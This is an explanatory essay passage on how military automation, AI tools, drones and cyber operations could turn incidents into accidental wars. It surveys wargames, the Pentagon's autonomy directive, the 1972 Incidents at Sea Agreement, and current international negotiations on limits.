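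### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Governments might also try to stop a rival's missiles by hacking the network that controls them. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to test how people would use such a weapon and how they would react to the threat of one. The game had 580 players in 115 teams. About seven in ten players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years' professional experience.

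Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in one of the country's regions and declared that it now ruled it. In the second, the neighbour invaded the rest of the country and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. Teams chose from 16 kinds of action and explained their plans in writing.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Another learned that the neighbour could use the same weapon against them. A third both had the weapon and faced it, and the control group did neither.

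No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. Every team that used them had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that had the cyber weapon and did not face one, and 11 per cent among teams that had it and faced one too. Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, but about half of all teams had the cyber weapon, so if it made no difference, the chance that all ten would have had it is roughly 1 in 1,000.

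In the game, teams that faced the cyber weapon but did not have it mostly became more cautious, some because they doubted that their own missiles would work. Many scholars had instead expected a country afraid of losing control of its missiles to fire them early. The teams with the cyber weapon were bolder. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 39 included hacking its command network, and 19 of those combined the hacking with attacks in other domains. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had not received the cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

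Fear that hackers could prevent retaliation did lead many teams to make dangerous plans to automate the launch or give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch. One team told commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a cyberattack that killed nobody could start a nuclear war, and a computer fault mistaken for a cyberattack might too. Another team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders", meaning orders to retaliate even if the leaders were dead, as with Perimeter.

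The players risked nothing by making these plans, because no opponent responded and no automatic system could malfunction. The researchers also made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be, so that if it had no effect in the game, a weaker one would be unlikely to matter either. The game is therefore better evidence of what tempts people than of how often they would act on it.

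Schneider and colleagues recommend building command networks with many small hubs and alternative routes, which would make attackers less confident. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that this is not enough if nuclear and conventional forces share the network, because the added complexity makes accidents more likely. She considers a dispersed network used only by nuclear forces the most resilient option, but also the least efficient and most expensive. Militaries are instead moving toward joint networks, mainly because these let everyone share the same data quickly.

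### The Hoover Institution's AI-enabled fleet

Schneider also runs crisis games at Stanford's Hoover Institution about AI in conventional forces. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas report in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* that players from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. Keating took part in a game of this kind in autumn 2025 and described it in his Vox article. He and his teammates played vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising President Xi Jinping.

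In the game, the Chinese fleet had an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire in response to threats. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but no one had used it in combat. If a fleet met 200 ships and aircraft a day, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about ten mistakes. The players switched the hub on but required a person to give the final order before it fired.

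A few days later in the game, the hub malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the Americans aboard. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an official alliance with Taiwan.

All the groups kept human approval switched on, however dangerous the crisis became, which suggests that officials would be reluctant to give it up. But the organisers had scripted the malfunction, so it happened despite the players' precaution. The game therefore tests how people react to an accident and cannot show how much human approval would help prevent one.

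### A jammed drone and a silent satellite

Most large military drones are programmed to take a set action, such as flying home, if they lose contact with their operators. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as planned, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

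In a crisis, a similar loss of contact could have effects in several domains. Imagine that two rivals, Norland and Sudria, have fleets near a disputed island:

| Minute | Event | What could stop the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sudria jams radio signals during an exercise and cuts off a Norlandic surveillance drone | The drone switches to a satellite link |
| 1 | The drone follows its preset rule and flies straight home, towards a Sudrian destroyer that arrived after planners chose the route | Norland calls to say it has lost control, or the rule tells the drone to circle |
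| 4 | The destroyer's automatic defences shoot the drone down | An officer has to approve the shot and recognises an unarmed drone |
| 5 | The drone's control station keeps trying to reconnect; Norland's network-defence software classifies this as a cyberattack and disconnects part of the network | A person has to approve cutting any link that carries missile warnings |
| 6 | The disconnected part includes a ground station, so data from a missile-warning satellite stops arriving | Engineers receive the satellite's signal at another station |

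After six minutes, Norland's leaders know that Sudria has jammed and destroyed their drone. They also believe that hackers are attacking their network, and they have lost contact with a warning satellite. Together these events look like the first stage of a planned attack, although nobody has been hurt and Norland's own software caused the loss of contact. As with other ambiguous satellite failures, the timing makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

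Suppose the safeguard at each of the five steps fails three times in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail in about one incident in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). A severe crisis could weaken all the safeguards at once, because crews are tired, more systems are in automatic mode, and jamming blocks the calls that might have explained what happened. If each safeguard then fails six times in ten, all five fail in about one incident in 13 (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078), which is 32 times as often.

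Norland would still go to war only if its leaders chose to. They could ask whether ground radars had detected any missiles, or wait. The joint network that spread the confusion could also help staff clear it up, if they can compare the drone's last position, the control station's records and the satellite's signal quickly enough.

### Whether firebreaks hold

Those who expect automation to lower the risk can argue that linked domains give leaders milder ways to respond. Norland could answer the loss of its drone by jamming the destroyer's radar or hacking a naval computer, much as Trump turned to cyberattacks on Iran in 2019. Surveys suggest that the public is often less eager to retaliate for cyberattacks than for conventional ones. The parties to a conflict also tend to pause at the firebreak, or boundary, between interfering with machines and killing people.

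It is hard to judge whether a response in another domain is milder. *Evaluating Escalation* (Lin-Greenberg, 2023) notes that research on escalation often ignores new technologies, and that the studies that cover them often compare just one with traditional forces. It proposes a way to place different means of using force on the same scale, but governments have no agreed scale. Sudria may consider blinding a satellite milder than sinking a patrol boat, while Norland, which relies on the satellite for missile warning, considers it worse. Suppose each side intends its reply to be 0.8 times as severe as the last blow, but the other side experiences it as 1.5 times as severe as intended. Each reply is then experienced as 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as severe as the last blow, so the exchange escalates even though both governments believe they are calming it.

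*Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (Hersman, 2020) argues that crises have become less likely to climb step by step from a minor clash to nuclear war, and may instead jump between levels in ways that neither side expects. Restraint can also be mistaken for aggression. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

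In the game about hacking nuclear command, 91 per cent of teams did not use nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. But players readily attacked the neighbour's nuclear command network, and many considered this less escalatory than other options. A government that had delegated launch authority in case of such an attack would consider it far more escalatory.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. Keating reports that false information flooded social media and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. On 10 May Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan airbase, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire later that day. Neither side used nuclear weapons, even after the Nur Khan strike, though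 it is unclear how close they came to doing so.

### Control after communications fail

Many of the ways automation could prevent a war depend on communications. A supervisor needs a link to a weapon to stop it, and officers need data from several sensors to recognize a false alarm. In a war, these links would be among the first targets.

A designer therefore has to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. If it stops attacking, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, its owner may be unable to call it off. In Ukraine, jamming has been a strong reason to let drones complete their attacks without an operator.

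Suppose that 100 such drones are in the air when two governments agree to a ceasefire, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the order to turn back. On average, five will keep attacking, and the chance that all 100 receive the order is below 1 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). A government that did not know about the lost links could easily mistake these attacks for bad faith.

Hersman told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system never exceed the authority a person has given it. Limits built into the weapon can meet that standard without a radio link, but some are easier to defeat than others. A drone programmed to stay on one side of a border needs an accurate position fix, and an enemy can corrupt that fix with false navigation signals. A time limit is harder to interfere with, because the drone can carry its own clock.

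## Rules and agreements meant to stop an incident becoming a war

A time limit on a drone's attacks addresses one step between an encounter and a war. Other measures keep rival forces apart, make errors rarer, help each side understand the other's intentions, or give people more chances to halt a response. Cutting the number of encounters and the chances of an error, a misreading and an unhalted response by 20 per cent each would reduce the risk of war by 59 per cent, since the four factors multiply and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

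### Keeping rival forces apart

In September 2018 North and South Korea agreed to keep drones at least 10 kilometres from their border in the west and 15 in the east. A drone kept that far back cannot cause a border incident, even if its software is faulty. But in December 2022 North Korea sent five drones across the border, and one got close to the presidential office in Seoul. South Korea fired at them, hit none, and sent its own drones north. Nobody died, but the agreement had collapsed by mid-2024.

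A buffer zone prevents most accidental crossings, so the remaining crossings look more deliberate. If a zone cuts crossings by 90 per cent but the other side is three times as likely to read each remaining one as hostile, the risk still falls to 30 per cent of what it was (0.1 × 3). Zones are harder to agree on where both governments claim the same water, as in much of the South China Sea.

### Limits inside the weapon

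The number of unexpected objects an autonomous weapon encounters depends on how large an area it searches and for how long. Suppose one fishing boat resembling a target appears per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. A drone that searches 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter ten of these boats on average. A drone limited to 100 square kilometres and one hour will encounter one boat every ten missions on average.

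Limits on the number of shots work best when they apply to a whole fleet. If 1,000 patrol drones may each fire twice, a software flaw they all share could still lead to 2,000 shots in a day. If the navy arms only 50 of them at a time, they can fire at most 100 shots before someone rearms them.

Similar limits appear in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by government experts negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It called for restrictions on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks. It also called for weapons that people can switch off in time or that disable themselves.

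These limits matter most after a weapon loses contact, because nobody can correct it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone is jammed, only the choices people made before launch are still relevant to who is liable. Those are also the only choices still relevant to escalation. A sensible peacetime default is for a weapon that loses contact to stop attacking and stay clear of other forces, even if its owner would choose a different default in war.

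Militaries also need rules for checking reports. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials found the chatbot's error only when aircraft were already in the air. A military could require someone who did not write a report to check its main claim against the original intelligence before anyone acts on it. Whether there is time for this depends on the situation. An extra hour of checking would make almost no difference with a cargo ship that takes days to cross an ocean, but a ship under missile attack could not wait that long.

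### When human approval is a formality

A person in or on the loop may still have no influence. For approval to be meaningful, the officer needs time to check, evidence other than the software's own conclusion, and some idea of what the system tends to get wrong. Refusing also has to be normal. +972 Magazine reported that soldiers using Israel's Lavender system often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, so they could hardly have caught most errors.

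Militaries sometimes lack time to check targets because they choose not to assign enough people to the work. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If a proper check takes half an hour per target, that is 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in one 12-hour shift. Trained reviewers are scarce, but a military that can launch 1,000 strikes in a day can probably find 42 of them.

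When a ship has no time to wait for approval, the human decision that matters is the commander's earlier one to turn on the automatic mode and set its limits. A supervisor who can stop the system is useful only if the fight lasts long enough for them to understand what is happening.

A military can test whether human reviewers catch bad targets by adding known false ones to the approval queue, with safeguards so that nobody can fire at them. Reviewers who reject 45 out of 50 are catching most of the false targets, but if they reject only five, the review is mostly a formality. The overall approval rate is a poor measure, since even careful reviewers would approve nearly everything if the software were nearly always right.

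### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect a crewed ship from missiles, are exempt. Uncrewed weapons whose operators pick the targets must not pick new ones themselves if they lose contact with those operators.

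According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, the directive requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. People often assume that the directive requires a human in the loop, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's reading fits the text better, since the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further human action and then explains how to get them approved.

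The testing rules are more demanding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a weapon must work as expected against enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. It must also complete its attacks within a set time and, under the directive, within a set area. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from its operator. These requirements would reduce the risk of accidental war if the Pentagon enforced them strictly, but outsiders seldom see the test results.

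CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision. The summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the aim as keeping autonomous weapons within the chain of command. That would help prevent unauthorised attacks, but not attacks that commanders authorise because of bad information.

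CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole sequence from sensor to shot. This would matter for accidental war because a program like Maven can influence an attack without being a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would rather update the definition than rewrite it completely, but also considers the lack of agreement about what the term means a serious problem.

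The Pentagon can change its directive but must tell Congress within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It must also report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law. Its chances of passing are uncertain, and the House version is less specific.

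Suppliers can also limit how their technology is used, but a government can switch suppliers. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until they were reliable enough. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and signed a replacement deal with OpenAI. OpenAI said its contract allowed only cloud-based use, which would keep its models from running inside weapons.

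### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed, killing its crew, after flying low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea. The two navies had been harassing each other for years, and both had begun to worry that a captain might fire back. On 25 May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow.

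The agreement banned simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and barred pilots from performing stunts over those ships or dropping objects near them. Ships following the other side's vessels had to stay out of their way. Captains agreed to use standard signals to explain what they were doing, and each side had to give notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail.

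After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Moscow and Washington. Senior officers also met every year to review the incidents, usually with little publicity. The rules made collisions less likely and a captain's intentions clearer, and the meetings let the navies settle complaints before politicians felt they had to respond.

Dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s, according to a commonly quoted count. A general improvement in relations in 1972 could explain part of the fall, but relations were very bad again by the early 1980s, when the number was still low. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the two navies had about 150 ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean but avoided a serious clash.

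The agreement could not stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet waters. No one fired. The agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, a gap that would matter more today because of underwater drones.

China and the United States have had much less success with similar rules. They agreed on standards for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet navy sailed all over the world and, like the American navy, wanted protection from harassment. China mostly meets American forces near its own coast, and American officials say it sees safety rules as seat belts for speeding drivers. The 1972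 agreement probably worked because both navies wanted fewer incidents, and copying its text will not make China want the same.

### An agreement for machines

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. The agreement would adapt the approach of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to uncrewed ships and aircraft, setting out how they should behave when they meet other forces. They also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

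Negotiators would settle the details, but they would have to make vague rules precise, because software needs a distance and a speed where a captain could interpret an instruction to approach with caution. For example, if an uncrewed boat had to turn away from a warship at 500 metres and the two were closing at 20 knots, there would be about 50 seconds before a collision. That is enough time for the boat to turn and for the warship's crew to see it turning.

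Such an agreement would also need a standard way to show that a vessel has no crew, a radio channel that a person at its headquarters monitors, and a duty to report a loss of control quickly. Annual meetings could review each incident's flight data and sensor records. Sharing such data already makes a claim of malfunction easier to believe, and if a treaty required it, a refusal would look more suspicious.

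Rivals can exploit precise rules, just as they can exploit any predictable weapon. If an uncrewed boat always turns away when another vessel comes within 500 metres, a few fishing boats could push it out of an area without firing a shot. Governments will probably publish some rules, such as warning lines, and keep others secret.

### Why software is hard to verify

Under the 1987 treaty banning medium-range nuclear missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how the inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads with a detector whose results independent experts could check. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because research into the inner workings of AI systems cannot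 yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

Software is also hard to inspect in practice. A weapon's owner could show an inspector a harmless version and install another afterward. Full access to the code would help the inspector's country find ways to defeat the weapon, and tests could still miss rare errors.

A government could make a later claim of malfunction easier to check by giving its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of a drone's software in advance. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the program that changes if anyone alters the program but reveals nothing useful about its content. After an incident, the government could show the program to a trusted third party, who would check that it matches the fingerprint and look for the fault. A match would show that the government had not written the program afterwards as an excuse, but it would not prove that the drone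 was running it.

The 1972 agreement avoided most of this problem because each navy could see whether the other was following the rules. The same is true of many possible rules for machines. A destroyer's crew can measure how close a drone came and record whether it turned away, without knowing why the drone behaved as it did. A hidden limit on the number of shots is much harder to check, since it may make no visible difference until a battle starts. Good behaviour in peacetime also does not show what the software will do after its owner switches it to a wartime mode.

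### What governments have agreed so far

The broadest American initiative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The endorsing countries promise to test military AI thoroughly, train people about automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not binding. Its first version included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left this out.

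President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so jointly. A month later Biden signed a defence law stating that AI should not compromise the principle that a person must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Neither the statement nor the law keeps AI out of missile warning or advice to leaders, where it could still affect the decision.

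A direct line between the American and Chinese militaries could be as useful as another declaration. In November 2025 Hegseth said he and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. Such channels help only if someone with authority answers during a crisis. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, American officials struggled for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts.

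Support for broader promises has weakened. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the final document, Pathways to Action. Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that declined. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the previous summit's document in 2024. The 2026 document was meant to turn earlier principles into practice, which may partly explain why fewer governments signed.

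Countries negotiate on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. After three years of work, the convention's expert group unanimously adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later presented the report, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

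According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft from that week would have allowed only people to change a weapon's targets and mission. In den Bosch said the adopted text still specifies how to exercise human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

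On 21 November 2026 the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding treaty or were open to it. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

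Both descriptions are fair. The group now has to draft an instrument, but any party can still block the result. Even if the parties agreed on a text, it would come too late to affect a crisis before 2029.

### Three objections

Sceptics argue that rivals will cheat and leave a government that keeps its promises worse off. This objection is strong for limits that a rival could break secretly for a large advantage, such as a cap on shots in wartime. It is much weaker for measures that help a government whatever its rival does. For example, the United States would be safer if it checked AI-written reports before boarding Chinese ships, even if China checked nothing. The objection is also weaker for rules about visible behaviour, because each side can respond to violations as they happen.

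Limits may also lead to lost battles, because a system that waits for approval can lose to one that does not. How much this matters depends on whether a war is already under way. In a hypothetical 10,000 peacetime encounters, one is a real surprise attack, and five produce false alarms on which an unrestricted system would fire. If waiting for approval adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing a ship in a real attack, the rule leads to the loss of 0.2 more ships on average and prevents five mistaken attacks. The rule is therefore worthwhile if 25 mistaken attacks would do more harm than the loss of one ship.

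In wartime, perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters are real attacks. No navy would accept the same rule then, because it would lose 200 ships to prevent five mistakes. This is a good reason to have separate rules for peace and war, as the 1972 agreement in effect did. Choosing between them is difficult in a severe crisis, when commanders want wartime rules and a mistake could start the war. A government could require a political leader to approve the switch to wartime rules in each area, so that a local commander cannot make it alone.

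The third objection is that the Geneva talks deal with the wrong problem. They centre on the laws of war, which mainly protect civilians and apply once fighting has begun. The December 2025 draft would allow autonomous weapons to target only military objects. That would spare many civilians, but the weapons could still target warships, radars and command posts, and a mistaken attack on one of these is especially likely to start a war between major powers.

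But some of the same limits serve both purposes. A weapon with a small search area and a short time limit is less likely to hit either a school bus or a neutral destroyer. The Geneva talks also bring American, Russian and Chinese officials together every year to discuss the subject. The larger gap is in rules for what to do after a mistake, such as whom to call and which data to share. Navies or defence ministries could settle these rules among themselves, without waiting for 128 countries to agree.

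### Rules for space and cyber operations

Few rules govern close encounters between satellites, although there are precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately if they saw signs of interference with their missile-warning systems and the situation could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement with China would give both governments a reason to call before assuming that a satellite that stopped responding was the start of an attack.

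The most useful new rule for space would probably require advance notice of close approaches and a working contact for each satellite operator. Governments could also agree on which satellite moves when two are on course to collide, and promise not to let bodyguard satellites ram or jam anything without human approval. Other countries could detect a ramming from the ground, but not whether a person had approved it. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites and create debris. More than 30 countries have made the same promise, and a violation would be easy to detect.

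Cyber operations are harder to regulate because so little of them is visible. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to them, so the American limits on autonomous weapons do not cover an AI agent that breaks into a power grid. The United States could extend its rules without anyone else's consent. It could require agents to stop working after a set time unless someone renews their permission, restrict them to listed networks, and forbid automatic counter-strikes.

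The most valuable promise rivals could make would be to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that in peacetime their forces would not interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. A ban on entering nuclear networks would go further by also covering spying. Each side would be tempted to cheat, and might not detect an intruder for years. Still, officers who knew their government had ordered its hackers to stay out would at least not start such an intrusion by accident.

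A hotline is easier to set up. The United States and Russia created one for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The warning did not settle that dispute, but a quick exchange of technical data could clear a country that is wrongly suspected, as Iraq was after the 1998 intrusions. A hotline would work best if technicians on both sides had already used it for small incidents.
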